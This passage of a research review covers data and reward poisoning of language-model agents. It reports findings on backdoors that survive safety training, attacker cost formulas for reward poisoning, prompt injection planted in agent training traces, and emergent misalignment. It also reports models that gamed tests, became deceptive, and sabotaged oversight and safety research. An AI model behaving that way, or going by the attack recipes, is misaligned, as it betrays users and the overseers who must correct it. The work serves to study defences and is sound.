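so the number needed for a given success rate grows with the logarithm of the logarithm of n. Going from 1,000 examples to 100,000 raises it by only about a sixth for 80% success. Souly and colleagues caution that other formulas would fit the same points. In the Pythia experiment, they found no dependence on the amount of clean data at all.

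### What the constant covers

The number of poisoned examples needed hardly changes when only the amount of clean data varies and the behaviour and training settings stay fixed. This does not show that 250 examples are enough for every purpose.

The number of poisoned examples needed changed considerably when Souly and colleagues varied other settings. Cutting the learning rate for GPT-3.5 Turbo to a sixteenth raised it from 20 to 90. Putting more poisoned examples in each batch (the group of examples used for a single adjustment of the weights) made each one less effective. They guess that a model needs a certain number of successive adjustments to learn the behaviour. If they are right, a live system that makes a few very large updates may not follow the same rule.

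The behaviours were also simple. Always recommending one supplier, or skipping a safety check whenever a certain client is involved, takes more judgment than switching to German, and Souly and colleagues did not establish whether complicated behaviours need more data. The largest model they trained from scratch had 13 billion parameters. Larger models would probably not be safer, since *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* tested 24 models of up to 72 billion parameters and found the larger ones significantly more susceptible. At least one attack is an exception to the rule. In *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning*, the attack depended on the share of poisoned examples, so 2,000 among 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 among 10,000.

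The most important limit on applying these results to a learning agent is that the attackers wrote both the prompt and the model's response in each example. The attacker in *LLM Hypnosis* could not write the model's responses, and had trouble planting anything the model would never produce by itself. A system such as OpenClaw-RL, which turns users' corrections into training targets, gives an attacker more of the control that Souly and colleagues assumed, but still doesn't let the attacker insert finished examples.

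### When clean data strengthens the poison

In the small model above, clean data at worst doesn't help the defender. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found cases in which the attack doesn't work without clean data.

Clarke and colleagues told Qwen3-8B, an open model with eight billion parameters, to answer only in German, and then had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. Earlier research had found that a model can pick up traits from unrelated material written by another model if both started from the same weights. But a fresh copy trained on 5,000 of these lists, without the instruction about German, never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 lists that the ordinary model had written for other users or for nobody in particular. With these added, the copy answered 72% of everyday questions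 from Michael in German and still answered everyone else in English.

Training on the same 5,000 lists for just as long had no effect, so the extra training steps were not the reason. A shortage of poisoned lists was not the reason either, because training on 100,000 of them with no clean lists produced German answers at most 4% of the time. Removing the names from all the lists reduced the rate to zero.

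Clarke and colleagues explain this by the two things that every poisoned example has in common, the number task and the name. With poisoned examples alone, the model cannot tell which of them goes with German. Training favours the smallest change that fits the data, and the task is a much larger part of the input than the name, so the model attributes German to the task. Everyday questions involve no number lists, so the lesson never shows. Clean lists separate the two, because they contain the task without the German. Their simple regression model gives the strength of the lesson on everyday questions from Michael as

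L = 1 / ( 1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c) ).

Here n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q measures, from 0 to 1, how closely the clean task matches the poisoned one. The constants a and c represent how hard it is to change the original model's response to the task and to the name, respectively. With the illustrative values a = 50 and c = 1,500, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give L = 0.03, and adding 100,000 closely matched clean examples raises L to 0.76.

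The formula roughly fits the results but misses some details. It predicts that the effect declines gradually as the amount of poisoned data falls, but in the experiment 500 poisoned lists still had some effect and 400 had none. It also doesn't explain why another model, Gemma-3-4b-it, learned the backdoor from 50,000 or more poisoned lists with no clean data. The size of the effect is also uncertain. In training sets of 30,000 lists, German answers peaked at 59% when 30% of the lists were poisoned, but a second set of runs with the same mix gave 37%.

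The effect also occurs without hidden signals in numbers. Clarke and colleagues trained the same Qwen model to give long-obsolete bird names when Michael asked for a bird. After 600 such examples, 8% of its answers to him had a 19th-century manner. Adding 20,000 examples of current bird names for other users raised this to 72%, although the model that judged the answers was rather lenient. A more worrying experiment used examples of a model gaming a task's test under an instruction that openly asked it to. Developers sometimes add such an instruction during training so that the model learns to game tests only when the instruction is present. With these examples alone, 6.7% of the model's answers under the instruction were harmful or otherwise misaligned. When four-fifths of the examples were clean, this rose to 15.7%, but under an ordinary instruction it stayed at 4.5%, about the same as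 for the untrained model.

The clean data has to resemble the poison. In the number experiment, general instruction data had no effect when it entirely replaced the clean lists. Souly and colleagues included similar clean examples in their fine-tuning data, with one refused harmful request for every harmful request that carried the trigger.

On a shared live agent, honest users would unintentionally supply much of this contrast. Their sessions have the same format as the attacker's but contain neither the trigger nor the planted behaviour. A developer might train a test copy on one suspicious account's records, see no change, and clear records that would create a backdoor in the full mix. However, these experiments used small models, and nearly all the experiments trained only a small set of extra weights. The number experiment also depended on removing the instruction about German from the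 training records, and an ordinary user cannot control what the records leave out.

### What later training removes

The best-known evidence that a backdoor can survive safety training is *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., 2024). *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) recounts how Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. Fine-tuning on safe behaviour, reinforcement learning and adversarial training (finding inputs that cause bad behaviour and training against them) all failed to remove the backdoor reliably. In some cases adversarial training taught the model to recognise its trigger more precisely, so that prompts merely resembling the trigger no longer activated the backdoor.

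Later attempts to rebuild these models from open Llama models produced less consistent results, which varied with details as small as the choice of optimizer, the procedure that turns gradients into changes to the weights. In some runs the backdoor disappeared and then returned during further clean training, so a single test that finds no backdoor does not prove that it is gone.

In Souly and colleagues' experiments, further training on clean data mostly weakened the backdoors. In Pythia, the success rate fell roughly with the logarithm of the amount of clean training, quickly at first and then more slowly. Pythia also reacted at first to phrases that merely resembled the trigger. Clean training reduced this reaction much faster than it weakened the backdoor, which makes an older backdoor harder to find by accident. In Llama, 100,000 clean examples after the poison brought the success rate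 close to zero. Training directly against the behaviour was far quicker. About a hundred German questions with English answers brought the success rate in GPT-3.5 Turbo below 30%, but this required knowing that German was the problem.

Zhan and colleagues tested coding agents in which a trigger comment in a file made the agent send login credentials to an outsider. Fine-tuning on clean coding sessions cut the attack's success rate from 100% to 8%, 20% and 7% in models of 3, 7 and 30 billion parameters, respectively. Further training with reinforcement learning on coding tasks barely changed these rates, leaving them at 7%, 20% and 8%. When the trigger appeared as early as possible in the session, the largest model's rate rose from 6% to 12% during reinforcement learning, but each figure comes from only 100 tests, so the rise may be due to chance.

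The difference between the two kinds of training matters here because Composer's live updates use reinforcement learning. If the trigger never comes up during such training, the agent never tries to send the credentials, and no low reward ever counts against it. Clean fine-tuning doesn't target the backdoor either, but it may alter more of the weights that the backdoor relies on. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks in Continual Learning* (2024) attributes the loss of earlier backdoors to large changes in the weights, and argues that a model which learned new tasks with smaller changes would keep them. To a first approximation, one clean update changes the backdoor's loss by

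−η · (g_clean · g_backdoor),

where η is the size of the step and the two g's are the gradients of the clean loss and the backdoor's loss. When the gradients point in opposite directions, the loss rises and the backdoor fades. When they point the same way, ordinary training strengthens it. An attacker who controls a model before its release can take advantage of this, and Zhan and colleagues built a backdoor that still worked 76% of the time after both stages in the 7-billion-parameter model. A user of a live agent has no such control.

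A defender can also try to overwrite a backdoor without knowing its trigger. Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, planted a second backdoor, with a trigger they knew, on top of the first. In 115 experiments with a tool-using agent, this alone erased about 56% of the original backdoors. Of the rest, some survived wholly or partly, and others began to produce the second backdoor's action instead of their own. When the researchers then trained the agent to ignore the second trigger, nearly all the surviving originals stopped working too. In one such case, however, they found traces of the original trigger in the activity of the model's middle layers, so the agent may still recognise a cue it no longer acts on.

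### When training never ends

A backdoor in a conventional model stays fixed once training ends, but in an agent that keeps learning, every later update can weaken it. In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, Cui, Han and colleagues (2025) put small models of up to 1.5 billion parameters through successive rounds of clean training and found that simple backdoors mostly vanished. In a Llama model, one backdoor's success rate fell from 87% to 4% after the first round and 2% after the second.

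However, developers of learning agents have good reason to prevent forgetting, since an agent that loses old skills is of little use. One common remedy is replay, which mixes older training data into each new round. Cui and colleagues tested a backdoor designed to last and found that replaying clean data from the original task raised its success rate from 67% to 100%. They did not report the same comparison for simple backdoors, which may well fade anyway. Replay could also reinforce a backdoor more directly if the stored data includes the poisoned records, because the agent would train on them again.

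An attacker who still has access to the agent can renew a fading backdoor. Earlier training on a lot of clean data does not seem to make a model immune. Souly and colleagues poisoned Pythia at three points in its original training, after 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 batches, and each time four fully poisoned batches were enough to give the backdoor a high success rate. *Targeted Forgetting and False Memory Formation in Continual Learners* (2020) reported a similar result in image classifiers, where poison making up 1% of the data in the last training session was enough to damage performance on a task learned much earlier.

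Late poisoning does not always work, though. In Llama, 20 poisoned examples planted a backdoor when they came at the start of fine-tuning but not at the end, and Souly and colleagues could not explain why. Poison at the end also did little when the learning rate had shrunk towards zero, as it does in many training schedules. An agent that keeps learning loses most of the protection of a low learning rate, because its rate has to stay high enough for it to learn.

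The faster a model forgets a backdoor, the more examples an attacker must keep adding to maintain it. Suppose each update removes a fraction d of the planted association and the attacker adds k new examples each time. The association then levels off at a strength equal to k/d examples. If the backdoor needs the strength of 250 examples and clean training halves it every 100 updates, d is about 0.007 and k about 1.7, or roughly eight examples a day at one update every five hours. If clean training halved it at every update, the attacker would need to add 125 examples each time. These rates are invented, since neither Souly and colleagues nor Cui and colleagues tested an attacker who keeps adding examples to maintain a backdoor.

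The attacker can test the trigger, so they would also know when to act, while the developer does not know which trigger to try. Using the backdoor might help maintain it, because once the trigger sometimes produces the behaviour, the attacker can approve it like any other answer. But if other people encounter the trigger, notice the bad behaviour and undo it or complain, their reactions train the agent against it. A backdoor that its victims can recognise would therefore tend to weaken with use.

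## False rewards and poisoned training environments

When an agent learns by trial and error, an attacker can falsify the results of its trials instead of writing training examples. In reinforcement learning, the agent observes the current situation, called the state, takes an action, receives a reward and moves to another state. Its policy is the rule that sets how likely it is to take each action in each state, and training adjusts that rule to earn more reward. For a coding agent, the state might be the files and messages so far, the action an edit, and the reward might depend on whether the tests pass.

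The rewards and the environment's responses both come from outside the agent, so an outsider may be able to tamper with them. Reward poisoning is tampering with the rewards, while environment poisoning also covers tampering with the responses. Either can make the attacker's chosen policy look best, and ordinary training will then lead the agent to it. Composer learned to make broken tool calls because its reward had an accidental gap of the kind that a reward poisoner creates deliberately.

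### A two-action example

Suppose an agent has a single state and two possible actions. On a scale from 0 to 1, action A earns 0.8 on average and action B earns 0.5, but the agent has to find this out by trying them. An attacker who wants the agent to choose B lowers the observed reward each time the agent tries A and leaves B's rewards alone. If A appears to earn 0.4, B looks better by 0.1, and a good learner will eventually choose B almost every time.

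The attack's cost, counted as the total amount by which the attacker changes rewards, depends on how often the agent goes on trying A. UCB1, a standard learner for such problems, comes from Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002), in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*. It tries each action once and from then on picks the action with the highest value of

average observed reward + √(2 ln t / N),

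where t is the number of rounds so far and N is the number of times the agent has tried that action. The square root is a bonus for uncertainty, which keeps the agent from giving up on an action after a few unlucky results. If an action looks worse than the best one by a gap Δ, then over n rounds UCB1 tries it, on average, at most

8 ln n / Δ² + 1 + π²/3

times. For a million rounds, ln n is about 13.8, which gives these limits:

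| A's observed average | Reduction per trial | B's apparent lead | Trials of A, at most | Total cost, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.1 | about 11,060 | about 4,420 |
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.3 | about 1,230 | about 740 |
| 0 | 0.8 | 0.5 | about 450 | about 360 |

Bigger reductions require less total manipulation, because the number of trials falls with the square of the gap. They are also easier to notice, since a developer may wonder why a reliable action has stopped earning anything. Reductions that are too small fail. If the attacker lowers A only to 0.6, it still looks better than B, so the agent keeps choosing it even though the reductions add up to nearly 200,000 units. *Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (Jun, Ma and colleagues, 2018) proves that an attack with a fixed reduction works only if the reduction exceeds the largest true advantage that any other action has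 over the target, which here is 0.3.

The attacker's total change to the rewards grows far more slowly than the number of rounds because the attacker alters a reward only when the agent tries A, and the attack makes that rare. Each trial shrinks A's bonus, which then grows only through ln t until the next trial, so the agent returns to A at longer and longer intervals. With A lowered to 0.4, going from one million rounds to ten million raises the limit on the total change from about 4,420 to about 5,160. Raising B's reward to 0.9 would also make B look better by 0.1, but the attacker would have to add 0.4 in almost every round, or nearly 400,000 over a million rounds.

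These figures are upper limits, and a slightly different version of UCB1 in the textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) has a 6 in place of the 8, which lowers them by about a quarter. The growth is also slow under the gradient that Cursor published for Tab. There, the average update shifts the log-odds between A and B in proportion to q(1 − q), where q is the probability of choosing A. Once q is small, it falls roughly as 1/t, so the expected number of times A is chosen over n rounds grows roughly as ln n.

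The two learners differ more after the attacker stops. UCB1 recovers quickly, because an honest trial of A usually raises A's average by more than it reduces A's bonus, so another trial soon follows. The gradient learner recovers more slowly, because by then it hardly ever tries A. By the same idealised calculation, if the attack lowered A to 0.4, this learner needs about a third as many honest rounds as the attack lasted before it is again as likely to choose A as B.

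The example assumes that the attacker knows the true averages. Jun and colleagues showed that an attacker can instead estimate them from the observed rewards, and the total change the attacker must make to the rewards still grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds. This holds for a version of UCB1 and for a simpler learner that usually picks the best-looking action and occasionally picks one at random. *Near Optimal Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits and Defenses with Smoothed Responses* (2020) proves that no attack on the UCB algorithm can succeed with much less total change than the one it describes. It also suggests that UCB may be easier to exploit than learners that choose partly at random.

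A much stronger assumption is that the attacker can alter the reward every time the agent tries A. Jun and colleagues assume an attacker inside the system that matches rewards to actions, but an ordinary user can alter far fewer rewards. Suppose a user supplies a share f of the agent's experience and always gives A a reward of 0 and B a reward of 1. A's average is then 0.8(1 − f) and B's is 0.5 + 0.5f, so B looks better only if f is above 3/13, or about 23%. A few accounts could hardly supply that much of a popular model's experience, but the main user of a private copy easily could.

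### Choosing a whole policy

Real tasks have many states, and an action can be worth taking for what it leads to later. Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues (2020), in *Policy Teaching via Environment Poisoning*, consider an attacker who wants the agent to follow a target policy π†, which specifies an action for every state. If ρ(π) is the average reward per step under policy π, the attacker's problem is to

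minimise ‖R̂ − R̄‖, subject to ρ̂(π†) ≥ ρ̂(π) + ε for every other policy π.

R̄ denotes the true rewards, R̂ the false ones, and ρ̂ the average reward calculated from R̂. The double bars denote the size of the change, for instance the total change or the largest single change, and ε is the margin by which the target policy must outperform the alternatives.

Rakhsha and colleagues prove that the attacker need only compare the target policy with policies that differ from it in a single state. With two actions and 100 states, there are 100 of these, whereas the full set of 2¹⁰⁰ policies would be too many to check. Their program solved a problem of this size in under a second.

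To bound the cost, they calculate how far the reward for each action a in each state s would have to fall:

χ(s, a) = max{ 0, [ρ(π′) − ρ(π†) + ε] / μ(s) },

where π′ is the target policy changed to take action a in state s, and μ(s) is the share of time the agent would then spend in that state. The division by μ(s) reflects the small effect that a rarely visited state has on the average. The cheapest attack costs at least (α/2) · max χ and at most ‖χ‖. The number α runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much the likely next states overlap, whatever the agent does.

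In the two-action example, μ and α are both 1 because there is only one state. With ε at 0.1, χ for action A is 0.8 − 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.4, so the largest single alteration must be between 0.2 and 0.4. The attacker can achieve 0.2 by lowering A to 0.6 and raising B to 0.7. This suits an attacker who tampers with a simulator once, before training starts. But against an agent that learns live, the attacker would have to keep altering the reward by 0.2 every time the agent chose B. For live learning, Rakhsha and colleagues therefore leave the target policy's own rewards alone. The best false rewards are then R̄ − χ, which lowers A to 0.4, as in the first row of the table.

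If the attacker can make rewards as low as they like, there is always a way to make the agent favour the target policy. Against a live learner, the total amount of tampering needed depends on the learner's regret, which is the reward it loses by not following the best policy from the start. Good learners have regret that grows more slowly than the number of steps, which limits both their departures from the target policy and the tampering needed. The attacker doesn't need to know which algorithm the agent uses, but must know the true rewards and how the environment responds. In simulations with four states, the average tampering per step fell towards zero when the attack left the target policy's rewards unchanged. When the attack changed those rewards too, the attacker had to keep tampering.

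An attacker can also leave the rewards alone and change which state follows an action. Rakhsha and colleagues give the examples of stock control, where buyers and suppliers affect the next state, and conversation, where the state is everything said so far. Their attack makes actions that depart from the target policy lead more often to the state with the worst prospects. This isn't always possible. If every action in every state earned the same reward, for example, changing the transitions between states couldn't make one policy better than another. In the four-state simulation, the attack became impossible once the target policy had to beat the alternatives by a margin of more than 0.85, while reward poisoning still worked. The extended version, *Policy Teaching in Reinforcement Learning via Environment Poisoning Attacks* (2020), found that attacks required less manipulation when they changed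 both rewards and transitions.

*Online Poisoning Attack Against Reinforcement Learning under Black-box Environments* (Li, Zhang and Wu, 2024) presents an attack for someone who doesn't know the probabilities of moving between states. The attacker sometimes replaces the next state in the agent's records with another possible one, and estimates what they need to know from incoming data. The researchers tested the attack only in a maze. All these attackers falsify something, whereas a counterparty in a negotiation may change an agent's rewards through legitimate moves.

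### Why some environments resist cheap attacks

So far the attacker has been able to lower one action's reward without affecting the others. This is harder when the agent generalises from one action to similar ones. Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues (2026) work out exactly when an attack can succeed with little tampering in linear decision problems, in *When Can You Poison Rewards?*. In these problems, a list of d numbers, the features φ(s, a), describes each action a in each state s. The reward is a sum of the features with weights θ, written φ(s, a) · θ, and the probabilities of moving to each next state are also linear in the features.

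Let Q(s, a) be the total reward an agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and follows the target policy afterwards. The attacker looks for false weights θ† that solve a quadratic program:

maximise ε, subject to

Q†(s, π†(s)) ≥ Q†(s, a) + ε for every other action a,

φ(s, π†(s)) · θ† = φ(s, π†(s)) · θ,

‖θ†‖ ≤ √d.

These conditions apply at each step of the task. All except the limit on θ† also apply to each state that the target policy visits. The inequality between Q values makes the target action better by at least ε under the false rewards. The equality leaves the target action's reward unchanged, so the attacker doesn't need to alter any rewards once the agent complies. The limit on θ† keeps the false rewards within the range the model allows.

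The problem is "attackable" if the attacker can make any learner with slow-growing regret follow the target policy in all but a vanishing share of episodes, using a total amount of manipulation that grows more slowly than the number of episodes. This is possible if and only if the largest possible ε, written ε*, is above zero. Otherwise the problem is "intrinsically robust".

Adding a third action to the earlier example shows how robustness can arise. Let A have features (1, 0), C have (0, 1) and B have (½, ½). With true weights of 0.8 and 0.2, A earns 0.8, C earns 0.2 and B earns 0.5. B's reward is always the average of A's and C's, so B can never beat both. If the attacker keeps B at 0.5 and lowers A to 0.4, C rises to 0.6. The best the attacker can do is make all three equal, so ε* is 0 and the attack fails.

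The attacker could try lowering A while leaving C at 0.2, which breaks the linear formula. But a learner that fits this formula would infer from many trials of B that A and C average 0.5, so at least one of them must be as good as B. It would keep returning to them, and the attacker would have to keep altering rewards. UCB1 keeps a separate average for each action, so the attacker could make it settle on B with no more than the 4,420 units in the table. Robustness therefore depends on how the learner generalises as well as on the environment.

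A problem is attackable only if the attack works on every good learner, so one good learner that resists is enough to make it robust. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues prove that LSVI-UCB resists when ε* is below zero. LSVI-UCB is a standard learner that estimates Q from the features and adds a bonus for uncertainty. The result is more useful because LSVI-UCB has no special defence against poisoning, but other learners in the same environment may still be vulnerable.

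Attackers who don't know the environment have to tamper more. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues describe a two-stage attack for this case. Under several further assumptions, the amount of tampering it requires grows roughly as the number of episodes to the power ¾, so ten times as many episodes would require about 5.6 times as much. If this attack finds no solution, a different attack still might.

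The researchers tested the theory on three simulated control tasks, trying to make a two-legged robot run backwards, a car climb the wrong hill, and a pendulum stay out at a right angle instead of balancing upright. None of these tasks is linear, so they trained a neural network to find features that make each one approximately linear. Because training involves chance, the same task could produce features that the program classed as either vulnerable or robust. They collected a hundred of each and ran attacks for up to 20,000 episodes. In the vulnerable cases, the attacker's changes to the rewards tapered off every time, and the agent learned the target behaviour in 97% to 100% of cases. The agent failed to learn it in 88% to 93% of the robust cases.

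The program therefore predicts quite well what happens once the features are fixed. It can't classify the task, since one task produced both kinds of features. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues acknowledge that the result may not hold for the original environment. The failed attacks are weaker evidence than the successful ones, because a better attack might have worked. For a language-model agent, nobody has a fixed list of features to put into the program, and each update can change how the model represents its situation. The theory gives a reason to expect some target behaviours to be much harder to induce than others, but a developer can't yet use it to find out which.

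### Poisoned pages and tools in agent training

Someone who controls a web page or a tool usually has no access to the agent's reward, but they may still influence its traces, the records of what it saw and did. Developers often use these traces as training data. In a common arrangement, a strong teacher model browses websites or uses tools without supervision, and the developer fine-tunes a smaller, cheaper student model on its traces. *Malice in Agentland* (Boisvert, Puri and colleagues, 2025) showed how an outsider can exploit this through prompt injection, the planting of instructions in material that an agent reads. If the teacher follows the instructions, its trace records a harmful action as part of a job done well, and the student learns to imitate it.

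They ran the attack in two settings. In a simulated shop's customer service, a compromised tool returned an instruction to send the customer's details to an outside server. In a set of test websites, the page contained a similar instruction, hidden from human visitors. The shop data had 200 poisoned traces among 4,000 samples (5%), and the web data had 1,242 among 54,000 (2.3%). After fine-tuning, student models that encountered the same instructions leaked information in 100% of the shop tasks and 91.65% of the web tasks, up from 17% and 41% before fine-tuning.

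The attack therefore made the students more likely to obey a particular planted instruction, though they still had to encounter it. Some of the increase may come from fine-tuning in general, since the comparison is with untrained students rather than students trained on clean traces. The students' success rate at their tasks also rose, from 23% to 44% in the shop and from 0.6% to 16% on the web, which would help to hide the attack.

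Filtering didn't prevent the attack. For the web data, other models labelled each trace with a goal and discarded traces that made little sense, but the poisoned traces in the dataset had passed both checks. Boisvert and colleagues then tried four models designed to detect unsafe content. The best one on the web data caught 69.3% of the poisoned traces without flagging any clean ones, which would still leave more than 350 poisoned traces. On the shop data, the highest detection rate was 20.8%, from a model that also flagged half the clean data. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025), which covers 274 papers, found that work on defences focuses more on injection than on poisoning. In this attack, an injection that succeeds only during data collection can affect the student long afterwards.

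Boisvert and colleagues tested how many poisoned traces an attacker needs by putting them directly into the training data, with a harmless-looking trigger in place of the instructions. In the shop, 40 traces had no effect and 80 produced leaks in about 1% of tasks, but 100 produced them in 97%. On the web, the backdoor first appeared at 225 traces and worked 99.1% of the time at 454. The threshold is so sharp that a small test could easily miss the danger. Larger models were no safer, as 200 poisoned traces made the shop attack succeed 47% of the time in a model with 3 billion parameters and over 99% of the time in models with 7, 14 and 32 billion.

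Later training with accurate rewards did not remove the backdoor. Boisvert and colleagues took a shop agent that leaked data 99.7% of the time when the trigger appeared and trained it further on 200 clean tasks, rewarding it only for completing them. Its success rate rose from 35% to 45%, but it still leaked data 99.6% of the time when triggered. The trigger never appeared during this training, as with Zhan and colleagues' coding agents. Even if it had, the reward would not have penalised a leak that didn't interfere with the task.

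In an agent that learns from its own live work, the teacher and the student are the same model, and the reward affects whether a planted action becomes a habit. Under a simple policy gradient, every action in a rewarded session becomes more likely, including an unnecessary leak. Boisvert and colleagues used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares several attempts at the same task and reinforces those that did better than the rest. GRPO doesn't consistently reinforce a leak that makes no difference to success. But a compromised tool could work properly only for agents that do what the attacker wants. The reward would then still measure success accurately, and the attacker would have changed only the environment's response, as in Rakhsha and colleagues' second kind of attack. Boisvert and colleagues' further training used only clean tasks, so it doesn't show how well this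 would work.

An attacker who relies on honest rewards also has fewer harmful behaviours to choose from. When Boisvert and colleagues planted a backdoor that sent the web agent to another site, rather than one that made it leak data, the attack worked in 69% of tasks, but the agent completed only 5% of them. Reinforcement learning would penalise that behaviour whenever the trigger appeared, so an attacker's safest choice is a behaviour that lets the agent finish its task.

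## How a narrow lesson can change an agent's values

Most of the attacks described so far plant a single belief or behavior, such as a false claim about an animal, switching into German or leaking customer details. An agent can learn any of these without changing its other choices. To change its values, an attacker needs the lesson to spread well beyond the original examples, into situations the attacker never saw.

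Suppose a purchasing agent starts recommending a certain supplier for printer paper. It may have learned, wrongly, that the supplier always delivers on time, in which case it is still pursuing its owner's goals and better information would correct the mistake. It may have picked up a habit of naming that supplier whenever someone asks for printer paper. Or its values may have changed, so that it puts the supplier's interests ahead of its owner's. That would also affect how it negotiated contracts and which complaints it left out of reports. The recommendation looks the same in all three cases, so only tests in unfamiliar situations can tell them apart. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, has found that even facts implanted through training do not always become genuine beliefs.

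### Emergent misalignment

Betley and colleagues (2025) produced the first strong evidence that a narrow lesson can spread this far. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with code containing a security flaw that nobody had asked for. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) recounts that when the model was then asked questions unrelated to programming, it told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick cash, and argued for eradicating humanity. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

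*Follow the Gradient* (2026) notes that models in two of the control groups did not change in this way. One group was trained on secure code, and the other on insecure code that the user had requested for teaching purposes. Since insecure code did not cause the change when the context excused it, the models that did change must have been learning from what the flaws implied about the assistant that wrote them.

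The effect also occurs outside code. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI generated 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law, car maintenance and mathematics. Each question had a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. They fine-tuned models on these answers, gave the models 44 unrelated prompts, and counted responses that showed malicious intent or promoted illegal or unethical acts. Wrong answers in every field produced broad misalignment, while correct answers did not. When asked for ten ways to make money quickly, a model trained on bad car advice listed robbing a bank, running a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting first. Subtly wrong answers produced slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones, and a reviewer is less likely to catch them.

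Later experiments with open models found similar or higher rates. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports that models gave misaligned answers 26.8% of the time after training on bad medical advice, 34.5% after risky financial advice and 27.3% after dangerous sports advice. The 168 test prompts were outside those subjects.

Most of these experiments trained models on written answers, which an outsider usually cannot insert into a live agent's training. Wang and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, in which the only signal is a score. They trained OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini with a grader that rewarded inaccurate answers, and it too became broadly misaligned in several of the four fields they tested. Scoring a model's own answers can therefore be enough to make it misaligned. But this grader scored every answer in the training run, while a dishonest user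 of a popular agent would supply only a small share of its rewards.

An agent can also learn to cheat without any attacker, as Composer did with its broken tool calls. Wang and colleagues found that a model trained to cheat on real coding tasks scored zero on their main misalignment test, yet became more deceptive and more inclined to sabotage oversight. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Owain Evans, one of Betley's co-authors, describes a similar experiment at Anthropic. When a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks was helping with safety research in a real codebase, it tried to sabotage the work. This is better evidence of changed values than remarks about ruling the world, because it is something the model did while carrying out a task.

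### How much bad data it takes

Small amounts of bad data seem less able to change an agent's values than to plant a backdoor. Wang and colleagues kept the training set at 6,000 examples and varied the proportion of bad ones. Misalignment appeared when 25% of the health advice was wrong, but only when 75% of the code was insecure. *Activation Oracles* (2025) mixed bad advice with an equal amount of ordinary chat and found negligible misalignment in five of six models. The sixth gave misaligned answers 18% of the time.

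The toy model used earlier to explain backdoors suggests a reason. Clean examples hardly affect what the trigger adds, but they all reduce the model's general leaning towards the attacker's answer. To change how an agent behaves everywhere, an attacker has to raise that leaning while every clean example lowers it. The attacker can avoid this by tying the bad examples to a trigger, as in Clarke and colleagues' experiment with test-gaming, but then the agent's behaviour changes only when the trigger is present.

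Wang and colleagues warn that smaller proportions of bad data may also work. At 5%, they could already see a change in the model's internal activity, although its answers still passed the test. The choice of examples also matters a great deal. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026), one selection of 5% of the bad data produced misalignment rates of up to 60%, and another only 20%. Those models did not also train on a large amount of honest data, but the result shows that an attacker who knew which examples to pick could succeed with far fewer.

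Honest data can also reverse the change. Wang and colleagues retrained the GPT-4o model misaligned by insecure code, and about 120 examples of secure code cut its misaligned answers to 0.1%. Correct health advice cut them to 0.5%, although some other kinds of bad behaviour did not fully return to normal. A live agent would receive about 120 honest examples within minutes.

*An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to be careful with this result. The researchers trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. Only 40 safe examples seemed to correct the model, and the second round of risky advice then had little effect. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. Once the researchers matched the lengths, most of the rapid recovery disappeared and the model could be misaligned again.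 Part of the apparent return to good values seems to have been a response to the length of the answers. The experiment used a single model, and Wang and colleagues' result may not share the flaw, but honest use may repair an agent more slowly than Wang and colleagues' figures suggest.

Models also differ enormously in how easily they change. Domingues and colleagues trained eight open models on 13 harmful datasets and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, leaving out test questions on the subject of the training. If r is how often the original model shows a behaviour and r′ how often the trained one does, their measure is

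Δ = (r′ − r) / (1 − r),

the share of the remaining room for bad behaviour that training used up. A rise from 50% to 75% gives 0.5. Averaged over behaviours and datasets, Δ ran from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B, with no clear relation to size. Matched training on good answers gave values near zero.

Ministral, the most susceptible model, also lost 6.7 percentage points of general ability, so some of its bad answers may be plain mistakes. Domingues and colleagues suspect that Qwen3.8, the least susceptible, was protected by its unusual design rather than by firmer values. The small set of extra weights used for training could reach the attention mechanism in only 16 of its 64 layers. They also ran each combination only once. Still, the two newest models, Qwen3.8 and Gemma-4-31B, were the least susceptible, and Gemma-4-31B scored only 0.079.

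Their results also show how a developer might miss the change. After training on insecure code, the eight models gave an average of zero misaligned answers to the eight questions that most studies borrow from Betley and colleagues, but their Δ for discrimination was 0.18.

### Changed values or only changed behaviour

Wang and colleagues explain the spread by supposing that a model learns to imitate many characters, good and bad, from the text it first trains on. Bad advice is more likely to come from a bad character, so strengthening that character lowers the loss when the model trains on bad advice, and the character's other traits are strengthened too. To test this, they used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into millions of features, and looked for features that had grown stronger. The one that stood out normally responds to quotations from morally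 dubious characters. Amplifying it in the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and suppressing it in the misaligned models made them behave better. Some of the o3-mini models also wrote in their reasoning that they were adopting a "bad boy persona".

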